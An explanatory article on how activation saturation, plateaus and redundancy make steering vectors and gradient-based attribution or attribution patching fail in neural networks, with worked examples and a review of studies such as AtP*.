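# How activation saturation affects steering vectors and gradient-based attribution

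## What do saturation, steering and gradient attribution mean?

A neural network computes its output through a series of arithmetic operations, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. An activation is saturated when changing it barely affects anything computed after it. The idea goes back to early networks, which used S-shaped functions that level off at both ends. A unit far out on either end barely responded to changes in its input.

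Saturation matters for two techniques that researchers use on language models. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, in order to change its behaviour, for instance to make it refuse a dangerous request. Gradient attribution uses derivatives to estimate which parts of the input, or which components inside the model, were responsible for an output. Both work best when a small change inside the network produces a proportionate change in the output. Where the network is saturated, steering may have very little effect, and an important component may have a gradient close to zero.

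So saturation is a plausible cause when either technique fails. But the term covers at least four different conditions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires some technical background.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position there is one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, one layer's update is roughly

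h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ and the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's two halves. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: at any depth it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever one layer adds therefore stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Steering relies on this persistence. Cancellation will turn out to matter as well.

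The attention half of a layer moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position a head computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The attention score between two positions is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other, divided by the square root of the vectors' length in dimensions. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

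weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / sum over all k of exp(score(k))

The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, then multiplies the result by another matrix to produce its output. The weights always sum to 1, however large or small the scores are.

The other half of the layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. Vaswani and colleagues' model had 2,048 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 512 dimensions.

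Most current models also normalise the stream before each half, rescaling it to a standard size. The traditional method is layer normalisation, but according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), models now usually use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Doubling every entry of the stream leaves the normalised vector unchanged. A layer's input therefore depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length, and the effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the stream.

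After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Many papers write out this step, including *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Where a single operation goes flat

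Unit saturation means that a single nonlinear operation is on a flat part of its curve, where its local derivative is near zero. The textbook example is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which rises from 0 to 1 and has slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). The slope is 0.25 at x = 0, 0.0066 at x = 5, and 0.000045 at x = 10, which is about 5,500 times smaller than at x = 0.

No particular slope marks the start of saturation. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a cut-off of 0.001, and the sigmoid's slope falls below that when its input is more than about 6.9 from zero. The paper studies training, where a flat unit is a problem because it passes back almost no signal to learn from. After an abrupt shift in the data, networks of units that saturate on both sides failed to recover in roughly half of the runs. In a finished model, whose weights no longer change, the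 problem is that a researcher who measures the slope at a flat spot learns nothing about what lies beyond it.

Transformers, however, mostly do not use sigmoids as the activation function of their MLP neurons. The original transformer used the ReLU, max(0, x), whose slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Many later models use the GELU, a smoothed ReLU introduced in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The GELU is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Its slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the standard normal density.

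| Input x | Slope of sigmoid | Slope of ReLU | Slope of GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0 | about 0 |
| −5 | 0.0066 | 0 | −0.000007 |
| 0 | 0.25 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1 | about 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1 | about 1 |

As the lower half of the table shows, a ReLU or GELU neuron with a large positive input transmits further changes at full strength, because its output has no upper limit. A sigmoid unit with the same input is stuck near its maximum. ReLU and GELU neurons are flat only when they are switched off, so the idea from sigmoid networks that a strongly active unit can no longer respond applies only partly to the MLPs of a language model.

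The GELU curve dips slightly below zero, and its slope is exactly zero at the bottom of the dip, near x = −0.75. Yet increasing the input by 1 from there raises the output by about 0.32. We therefore can't tell from a zero gradient at one point whether the curve is flat over a wider range.

Attention still follows an S-curve. If one score varies while the others stay fixed, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP*. The slope of an attention weight s with respect to its own score is then s(1 − s), which also follows from the general softmax derivative in *LASER* (2024), a paper on how small attention weights weaken the training signal. The slope is 0.25 at s = 0.5, but only 0.0099 at s = 0.99 or s = 0.01, so a small change in score barely changes the weight when a position gets either nearly all of the attention or almost none.

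For example, if a weight starts at 0.99, lowering its score by 4.6 reduces it to 0.5, a fall of 0.49. A linear estimate using the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 4.6 × 0.0099, or about 0.05.

Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push the softmax into regions with "extremely small gradients", so they divided the scores by the square root of the key dimension. If the entries of a 64-dimensional query and key are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has a standard deviation of 8, and dividing by 8 brings it back to 1. But the entries of a trained model's queries and keys are not independent random numbers, and training can still produce large scores despite the division.

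### Steering

The formula for steering is short. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the residual stream h by

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is the number that sets how far to move along it. A common recipe for v is the difference of means. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, illustrate it with code safety: run the model on a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious ones, average the internal vectors within each set, and subtract the malicious average from the safe one. Adding the result to the stream on a new prompt should push the model towards safe answers.

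Researchers use steering to test whether moving a model's internal state in a given direction changes its behaviour, and how far they have to move it. If the behaviour changes, that is evidence that the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues caution that the added vector may affect several features at once or work through pathways the model does not normally use, so the result does not show how the model itself produces the behaviour.

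### Attribution and patching

Researchers use the remaining methods to find the causes of an output that the model has already produced. These methods need a metric M, a single number computed from the output. Most also need a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt. For example, the clean prompt could be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model should complete with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt could be "The Colosseum is in the city of", for which the answer is "Rome". A suitable metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

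Gradient attribution, in its simplest form with a reference point, gives the i-th input the score

(x(i) − x′(i)) × ∂M/∂x(i)

where x is the actual input and x′ the reference, often a vector of zeros or an average input. Some versions leave out the first factor and report the gradient alone. The question is which inputs mattered for this output and by how much, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that any answer is relative to the reference. Among the requirements they list for a good method is sensitivity: a feature that changes the prediction must receive a nonzero score. A gradient from a saturated point can break that rule. Integrated gradients, a variant that averages the gradient along a path from the reference to the input, is an attempt to restore it.

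Activation patching does without derivatives. For a component n (a neuron, an attention head, or a whole layer's output at one position), the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites n's value with the value it had on the corrupted prompt, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records

M(clean run with n overwritten) − M(clean run)

This measures how much the output changes when that one component takes its value from the other prompt. Some researchers instead put clean values into the corrupted run. Both versions involve making the full change and measuring its effect directly, so researchers use them as the standard for judging faster methods.

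It is also expensive. Every component needs its own run of the model, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. If a is the component's clean value and δ the difference between its corrupted and clean values, then the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is

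δ · ∇M(a)

with the gradient ∇M taken at the clean value. The researcher is asking roughly what patching would do, for every component at once, and gets the answer from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is exact if the metric changes along a straight line between a and a + δ. Any curve in between is error.

Edge attribution patching applies the same estimate to the connections between components. For a connection e that carries the value h(e) from one component to another, the score is

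(corrupted h(e) − clean h(e)) · ∂M/∂h(e)

and the question is which connections carry the information that matters. (Barez and colleagues write the difference the other way round, which flips the sign and nothing else.) By keeping the highest-scoring connections, researchers assemble a circuit, a subset of the model that they claim produces the behaviour. If a score is near zero because of saturation, a connection that belongs in the circuit may drop out of it.

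### Four conditions with one name

Unit saturation, the flatness of a single operation, is the narrowest of the four conditions. For example, an attention weight of 0.99 may barely move when its score changes slightly. This doesn't imply that the model's output is also flat, because other heads and neurons may still respond to a change in the residual stream and can carry it to the output.

An activation plateau is a region of internal states over which the network's output changes little, regardless of what individual units do. It depends on all the downstream computation together. Suppose a researcher adds a short random vector to the residual stream halfway through the model and the next-token probabilities barely change, while a longer vector in the same direction changes them sharply. The starting state then lies on a plateau. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*,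 attribute most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinearities in the downstream network rather than to the curvature of the patched component. This is a good reason not to infer the network's behaviour from that of its parts.

Redundancy, or self-repair, can produce a zero gradient without a flat curve. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the metric, and a later component adds 5 minus whatever the head added. The total is 5, and it stays 5 if the head's contribution is removed, because the later component makes up the difference. Every step is linear, so none of them saturates, but the gradient of the metric with respect to the head's output is still zero, and so is the effect of patching the head. A larger intervention on the same head would not change the total either.

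Response saturation means that the measured effect of an intervention levels off as the intervention grows. For example, a steering vector might make a model's answers more cheerful up to some strength α, beyond which increasing α adds nothing. The term doesn't specify the cause, which may lie in the network or only in the choice of metric. If there are only two possible answers, raising the logit difference between them from 5 to 10 raises the probability of the leading answer from 0.9933 to 0.99995. The effect looks saturated on a plot of probability, even though the logit difference has doubled.

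The four can occur together, and a single experiment often cannot distinguish them. They call for different remedies, so each reported failure of steering or attribution requires finding out which of them is responsible. The three questions to settle are whether saturation makes some internal states hard to steer, whether it hides important components from gradients, and whether it makes the resulting explanations wrong. The last two are easy to confuse. A near-zero gradient can correctly indicate that a tiny change would have no effect, and the explanation is wrong only when someone takes the gradient to mean that the component does not matter.

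## Why can an input that matters receive a gradient near zero?

A gradient is a slope at a single point. An input can raise the output a long way and then stop having any further effect, and a slope measured after that point is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small example, a network with one input and one ReLU:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

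The function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x when x is below 1, where the ReLU is on, and stays at 1 from x = 1 upwards, where the ReLU is off. If the reference is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 2, F rises from 0 to 1 between them. Since x is the only input, the whole increase is due to x. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so gradient attribution, which here multiplies the input by the slope, gives x a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

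In this network, a large input switches the neuron off because x enters with a minus sign. Similarly, a word that matters because it switches a neuron off receives no gradient through that neuron.

In this example, gradients violate the sensitivity axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues. When an input and a reference differ in exactly one feature and produce different predictions, the axiom requires that feature to receive a nonzero attribution. Gradients do satisfy a companion axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. An input with a zero gradient may therefore be irrelevant, but it may also be one that matters.

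A gradient of exactly zero is a special case. Sarpong and Commey use a smoother function, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), with a reference of 0 and an input of 1. The function rises by 0.993 between them, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034. A score of 0.034 satisfies the sensitivity axiom because it is nonzero, even though it accounts for only about 3% of the change. It fails a stricter requirement, completeness, which says that the attributions must add up to the difference between the predictions at the input and the reference.

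Taking the slope at the reference instead gives an error in the other direction:

| Function | True change | Estimate from slope at the input | Estimate from slope at the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 − exp(−5x), from 0 to 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 5 |

Integrated gradients would give the true change in both rows.

### How early an image classifier goes flat

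Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had already observed this problem in Inception, a 22-layer classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes (*Gradients of Counterfactuals*, 2016). Inception gave one photograph a score of 0.9938 for "reflex camera", but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the high score did not depend on them.

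They took thirty randomly chosen images, multiplied every pixel by a number α, and plotted the score of the winning class as α rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original image). All the curves flattened as α increased, and most were flat by α = 0.2, when the image had a fifth of its normal brightness. The gradient is normally taken at α = 1, long after the score has stopped changing.

The final softmax cannot output more than 1, but this limit can't be the whole explanation. Some of the curves levelled off at scores well below 1, and the scores before the softmax flattened too. Activations in the intermediate layers also stopped changing much as the image approached full brightness. In a later example from the same image collection, *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) shows a logit that climbs from 0 to 7.2 between α = 0 and α = 0.2 and then saturates. This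 looks more like an activation plateau than the saturation of any one unit, except that here the researchers varied the input rather than an internal state.

The flat curves may show only that Inception ignores brightness. A dim photograph of a camera still shows a camera, and Sundararajan and colleagues expected the network to tolerate changes in intensity. A flat curve means that the pixel gradients, each weighted by the pixel's intensity, add up to about zero, which could happen if large gradients of opposite sign cancelled. For the camera photograph, however, the average size of the gradients, regardless of sign, was nearly zero at high α and much larger at low α.

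The location of the largest gradients also changed as α increased. At low α they were on the camera, and the area above it gained importance only at higher α. Since a heatmap shows relative sizes, the remaining gradients elsewhere look bright once the camera's gradients have shrunk. This would explain the misleading heatmap at full brightness, and it means that saturation can raise the ranking of irrelevant inputs as well as lower that of important ones.

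An accurate network can contain a lot of saturation even though flat units obstruct training. The researchers hypothesized that this happens because the gradients of important features saturate only after the network has learned those features adequately and the input lies far from the decision boundary. If they are right, gradients are least informative about the features that a model has learned best.

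The hypothesis has had little direct testing. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* doesn't follow a network through training. The closest recent evidence is from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, and it concerns components rather than inputs. The study found that attribution patching's estimates correlated negatively with measured patching effects at convergence, when training has settled. This timing fits the hypothesis, but vanishing gradients would only make the estimates small and wouldn't necessarily reverse their order, so another cause may also be involved.

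The 2016 study also tested a language model built on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network common before transformers. When the researchers scaled the embeddings of the first ten words in each of 20 passages, all but one of the curves flattened around α = 1. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, while its integrated gradients score was 0.6609. The second score fits how an English speaker would predict "than", but the example doesn't show whether the network relied on the same word.

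### A network built by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided this difficulty by setting every weight of several LSTMs by hand. One of these LSTMs reads a string of the letters a, b, c and d and decides whether it contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily side by side. In the string "accb", the a and the b form a pair and the two c's contribute nothing, so a correct attribution should highlight the a and the b and give the c's zero.

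The network counts, and its counters move in steps of v = tanh(u), where u is a constant that Hao could choose. The tanh function is an S-curve running from −1 to 1, so a larger u puts the units on a flatter part of the curve. Its slope is 0.71 at u = 0.6, 0.0013 at u = 4, and 0.00000045 at u = 8. The network classifies strings identically and for the same reason at all these settings, so varying u is a clean test of unit saturation.

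Hao raised u from 0.6 to 64. As u rose, the gradient-based scores for the letter a fell and those for the letter b increased, although the two letters mattered as much as before. At u = 8, gradient times input gave zero for every letter. Integrated gradients was far more resistant and still produced nonzero scores at u = 64, but its heatmaps at u = 8, 16 and 64 looked different from one another, even though v differed by less than 0.001 between the three networks. In another of Hao's networks, which predicts the next closing bracket and contains much more heavily saturated units, integrated gradients also gave only zeros.

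Hao ran a separate test on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it. The test network checks whether a string has more a's than b's by adding to a counter for each a and subtracting for each b. Its gates are sigmoid units that should multiply the counter by 1. Hao set the gates to σ(m) and saturated them further by raising m from 4 to 12, using 1,000 random strings that each contained at least one opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. The proportion of strings in which LRP assigned no relevance to such a stretch rose from 0.2% to 99.8%.

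In this design, the network also became more accurate as it saturated. Its accuracy rose from 90.1% at m = 4 to 100.0% at m = 7, where 22.0% of the heatmaps were blank.

LRP fails for a different reason than the gradient does. It divides relevance in proportion to the units' values, so a flat slope does not cause the failure. According to Hao, when the gates are almost exactly 1, an a and a b cancel almost exactly, so the counter returns to zero and there is no relevance left to distribute. Looser gates leave a small remainder in the counter, which LRP can use. A method that avoids gradients may therefore still fail in a saturated network.

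### Two inputs that can each do the whole job

An input can also score zero because another input can take its place. In Hao's string "aacb", either a can pair with the b, so each a is dispensable while the other is present. Both a's scored zero under gradient times input and under occlusion, a method that removes an input and measures the change. Saturation did not cause these zeros, because Hao used u = 0.7 here, well short of the flat part of the curve.

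The ReLU example needs only a second input to show the same thing:

F(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

With both inputs at 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. In the one-input version, making the full change to the input reveals an effect that the gradient doesn't show. Here, the effect appears only when both inputs change together. The sensitivity axiom doesn't apply, because it covers only cases where a single feature differs from the reference. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1 but doesn't determine how to divide the credit.

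In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) created images with this situation. They took a trained classifier, kept its weights fixed, and placed two patches on a background of random noise. They then optimised the patches' pixels until either patch alone produced the same score as both together. They call the result feature saturation, but in this report's terms it is redundancy. Since the patches contribute equally, they wanted an attribution method to credit them equally, and they measured this by the correlation between the credit given to the two patches.

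On that measure the clear winner was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through ReLUs. But the researchers had also run a test with a "null" patch, which they had optimised to have no effect on the output in question. There a good method should score close to zero:

| Method | Two redundant patches (higher is better) | Null patch (lower is better) |
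|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Plain gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.212 | 0.534 |
| Extremal perturbation | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Guided backpropagation assigned high attribution to a patch that had no effect. A method that highlights every patch will also highlight both redundant ones, and Khakzar and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that it divides credit fairly. Extremal perturbation, by contrast, searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction. One of the redundant patches is enough, so the method tends to drop the other. This result is useful for finding out what would suffice for the prediction.

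The correlation has its own weakness because it ignores the size of the scores. Two scores that are both close to zero can still rise and fall together from image to image. The plain gradient's correlation of 0.310 is higher than that of integrated gradients, but it is therefore not evidence that the gradient's score for either patch was large enough.

### Few measurements in current language models

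Recent papers on language models often cite saturation as a reason to distrust gradients, but very few measure how much of the unreliability it causes when gradients are used to score input tokens. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to choose tokens for steering, is typical. It lists saturation among the weaknesses of plain gradients and finds integrated gradients the most reliable of the methods it tried. But integrated gradients also uses a reference point and averages gradients over many inputs, and either difference could explain its advantage.

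Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue on theoretical grounds that the derivative for a token can be zero even when a finite change to the token would alter the prediction. They tested ten attribution methods on GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, using paragraphs that joined an irrelevant story excerpt to a passage containing the answer to a question. They scored each method by the credit it gave to the words supporting the answer minus the credit it gave to the story. Their own method scored between 4.25 and 5.10, and integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28.

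This is weak evidence about saturation. HETA combines attention flow, curvature, and the effect of masking a token, so its lead can't be attributed to any one of them. The size of the lead is also hard to interpret, because HETA's scores are never negative and the metric normalises them to sum to one, which should make values above 1 impossible. Integrated gradients was designed to deal with saturation, so its poor result suggests, if anything, that saturation was not the main obstacle.

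The evidence is firmer for the softmax at the end of the model. Like an attention weight, the probability p of the predicted token barely changes with its own logit once p is close to 1. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits instead of probabilities, partly for this reason. The log-probability has a similar problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which is about tracing predictions to training examples, shows that the gradient of log p contains the factor 1 − p, and that switching to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes this factor.

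*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) illustrates this with two redundant cues that support the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a fall of more than a third, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. This response saturation comes from the choice of metric, and is easy to fix by explaining the log-odds instead of the probability. That does not fix flatness earlier in the network, which was common in Inception.

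The attention softmax inside the model may also cause near-zero gradients. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) softens it when computing gradients, but does so to find circuit components rather than important input tokens, and the problem it addresses is partly redundancy. The literature lacks an experiment like Hao's that varies saturation in a trained transformer while holding the prediction fixed. Short of that, someone could repeat the 2016 scaling test on a current model and compare each token's gradient score with the effect of removing the token.

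### Is the gradient wrong?

These zero gradients are correct. At x = 2, changing x to 1.99 or 2.01 leaves F at 1. The gradient measures the effect of small changes like these, so it is a mistake to read it as a measure of the input's importance.

This is mathematically correct, and much of the attribution literature broadly agrees with it. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where integrated gradients splits the credit equally if the reference is (0, 0) and gives all of it to x₂ if the reference is (1, 0). Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone states which question they are meant to answer. In Nguyen's tests on 120 questions, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the attribution for the next token and the user's question received 25%. Those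 figures are fine as an account of the next token, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the prompt hardly mattered.

The camera photograph is also consistent with this defence. Blacking out an area is a large change, but the score may well be most sensitive to tiny changes in the pixels above the camera.

But this defence covers only the bare gradient. Gradient attribution usually multiplies the gradient by the input's distance from the reference, which turns it into an estimate of the effect of a large change. For F, that estimate is 0 and the true effect is 1, so the estimate is wrong. The defence doesn't cover attribution patching either, because attribution patching is meant to predict the effect of a full replacement.

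A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the input, which is rarely what people want to know about text. A word can't be reduced by 1% the way a pixel's brightness can, and a slightly changed embedding generally corresponds to no word. Someone who asks which words led to an answer wants to know what would happen if a word were absent or different. The gradient at the existing prompt answers that only if the output changes roughly linearly between the two prompts. Gradients are more directly useful when the planned intervention is itself small and continuous, as with a weak steering vector. In that case, a gradient near zero correctly predicts that the intervention will have very little effect.

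## When does attribution patching miss a component that matters?

Attribution patching exists because activation patching takes so much compute. In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method under that name, Nanda calculates the saving for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 attention heads. On a 100-token prompt, activation patching every head at every position takes 48 × 25 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, a 30,000-fold saving.

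Nanda recommends ranking all the components by the estimate, then actually patching the top ones. Kramár and colleagues work the same way and call the second step verification. Verification exposes an overestimate with one extra run, but a component whose estimate is too low never reaches that step, so the error goes unnoticed. False negatives are therefore the errors to worry about, and a gradient taken at a saturated point is an obvious cause of them.

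### Attention that starts on a flat stretch

Suppose an attention head reads from two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's. The first position's attention weight is then σ(6) = 0.9975, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.0025. If patching in the corrupted key at the first position lowers its score by 8, the gap becomes −2 and the weight drops to σ(−2) = 0.12, a change of −0.88. Attribution patching's linear estimate of the change is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, about 45 times too small.

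Suppose also that the metric falls by 3 when all of the attention moves from the first position to the second, and in proportion when only some of it moves. Patching the key then lowers the metric by 2.63, while attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.06. Attribution patching would probably rank this key low among thousands of components.

The size of the error depends on where the patch starts and where it ends:

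| Score gap before | Score gap after | True change in weight | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| −2 | 6 | +0.88 | +0.84 |
| 6 | −6 | −0.995 | −0.03 |
| 6 | 12 | +0.002 | +0.015 |
| 0 | 6 | +0.50 | +1.50 |

The first two rows describe the same pair of states in opposite directions. The estimate misses nearly all of the effect when it starts from the flat end, but is almost right when it starts from the other end. In the fourth row, the weight starts on a flat stretch and stays there, so the patch has little effect and the small estimate does no harm. Saturation at the starting point produces a false negative only if the patch is large enough to leave the flat region. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a position with a small attention weight w gets a large one only after its score has changed by about log(1/w), which is about 6 for a weight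 of 0.0025.

The last row has the opposite error, an overestimate. The softmax is steepest when the gap is 0, and a straight line with that slope predicts a weight of 2, which is impossible. Nanda predicted both errors. The linear estimate misses the effect when a patch moves a nonlinearity out of saturation, and it is too large when a patch moves the nonlinearity into saturation. Nanda was not very worried about the overestimates, because verification catches them.

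A near-zero gradient on an attention score can also have a cause other than saturation. With two positions, the derivative of the metric with respect to the first score is

s(1 − s)(g₁ − g₂)

where s is the first position's weight, and g₁ and g₂ are the derivatives of the metric with respect to the two weights. (This is the two-position case of a formula in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.) Saturation makes s(1 − s) small. But g₁ − g₂ is small whenever the two positions supply the same information, even at s = 0.5, where the softmax is nowhere near saturated. That is redundancy. Patching one key really does have little effect in that case, so attribution patching agrees with activation patching, and a better treatment of the softmax would change nothing.

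### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives in the open language model Pythia-12B. In one test, the clean prompt gave the city as Barcelona and asked for the country, and the corrupted prompt replaced Barcelona with Beijing. The metric was the negative log-probability of "Spain". They treated the query, key, value and output of every attention head at every token position as separate components. They patched each one to measure its true effect, then plotted its rank by true effect against its rank by attribution patching. Many components with large true effects ranked low under attribution patching, and most of these were queries and keys.

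Queries and keys feed directly into the softmax, so one would expect saturated attention to make attribution patching less accurate for them. For many of the missed components, patching also caused a large change in some attention weight.

Their remedy is to stop using a straight line for the softmax itself. For a query, the method works as follows. Run the model on both prompts and keep the queries and keys. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the exact attention weights that the patch would produce. Subtract the clean weights, and only then use a gradient:

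estimate = sum over positions k of (patched weight(k) − clean weight(k)) × ∂M/∂weight(k)

In the two-position example, the weights change by −0.88 and +0.88. The estimate is −2.63, which is exact because the example assumes that everything after the softmax is linear.

Keys take more work, because many later positions read the same key. Recomputing every softmax for every key would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. But changing one key changes only one score in each softmax. The other positions keep their relative proportions, and the new weight follows from the old one:

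new weight = σ(log(s/(1 − s)) + change in score)

In the example, log(0.9975/0.0025) is 6, subtracting 8 gives −2, and σ(−2) is 0.12. With this shortcut, the compute grows only with the square of the sequence length, as in ordinary attention. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Correcting only the linear approximation of the softmax removed many of the false negatives in the Barcelona test. This is better evidence for the diagnosis than the large changes in attention weight, which can occur even when a patch doesn't start where the softmax is flat. The correction could help only if that approximation was causing errors. This result doesn't prove that every softmax involved was saturated, since the correction also accounts for ordinary curvature.

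It is less clear how common the problem is. The rank plots don't include a count of the misses, but when Kramár and colleagues looked for only 90% of the most important components, the amount of computation needed to find them suggested that the full method's false negatives were a small minority. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda had found that the plain estimates matched activation patching well for queries, keys and attention patterns, and badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Nanda's test used a different task (working out which of two people receives a bag) and patched clean values into the corrupted run, so the gradient came from the corrupted run instead of the clean one. Any of these differences might explain why the estimates for queries and keys were better there.

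The fix can also miss earlier components that act through queries and keys, because it corrects only the scores of the queries and keys themselves. For example, a neuron in layer 3 may matter only because it changes a query in layer 10. If the attention there is saturated, the neuron's gradient still passes through the flat part of the softmax and comes out near zero, so the neuron gets a score near zero even though the query is scored properly.

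The same is true of neurons that act through other neurons. Kramár and colleagues score each neuron by its value after the activation function, so the neuron's own flat region does not affect the estimate, but a later neuron in its flat region can still hide the first neuron's effect. For connections between components, they propose a version that handles both cases by estimating how the earlier component changes the input to the later softmax or activation function, recomputing that function exactly, and using a gradient from there on.

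### Effects that nearly cancel

The second class of false negative occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It doesn't involve saturation, and Kramár and colleagues call it unrelated to the first class. A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose that patching a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a true total of 0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

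Attribution patching can miss a component in this way even when neither path is flat. Both gradients can be large and nearly correct, and the error is serious only because the two effects almost cancel. Unlike in full self-repair, where the effects cancel exactly and the true patching effect is zero, activation patching finds an effect here that attribution patching misses.

GradDrop, the remedy, computes the estimate once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This removes every indirect path that runs through the layer. The method then takes the absolute values of these estimates, adds them up and divides by L − 1, where L is the number of layers. (It divides by L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer removes its effect altogether.)

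Suppose the model in the example has 10 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through layer 7. Dropping layer 7 gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other eight leaves it at 0.01. The result is 1.08/9 = 0.12. This is close to the true 0.10 only by luck, and with 40 layers it would be 0.035. But the component has moved up the ranking, which is enough for a filter. GradDrop and the query-key fix together make up AtP*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose.

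GradDrop needs L backward passes, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. The evidence that it recovers neurons whose direct and indirect effects cancel is somewhat limited. Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio of direct to total effect for the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop most clearly recovered. A ratio far above 1 means that an indirect effect cancels most of the direct one. Two of the neurons had ratios of 12.2 and 5.35, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain its recovery, though two indirect paths may have cancelled each other.

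Close cancellation also tends to be specific to a prompt. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs. They recommend full AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they recommend the query-key fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

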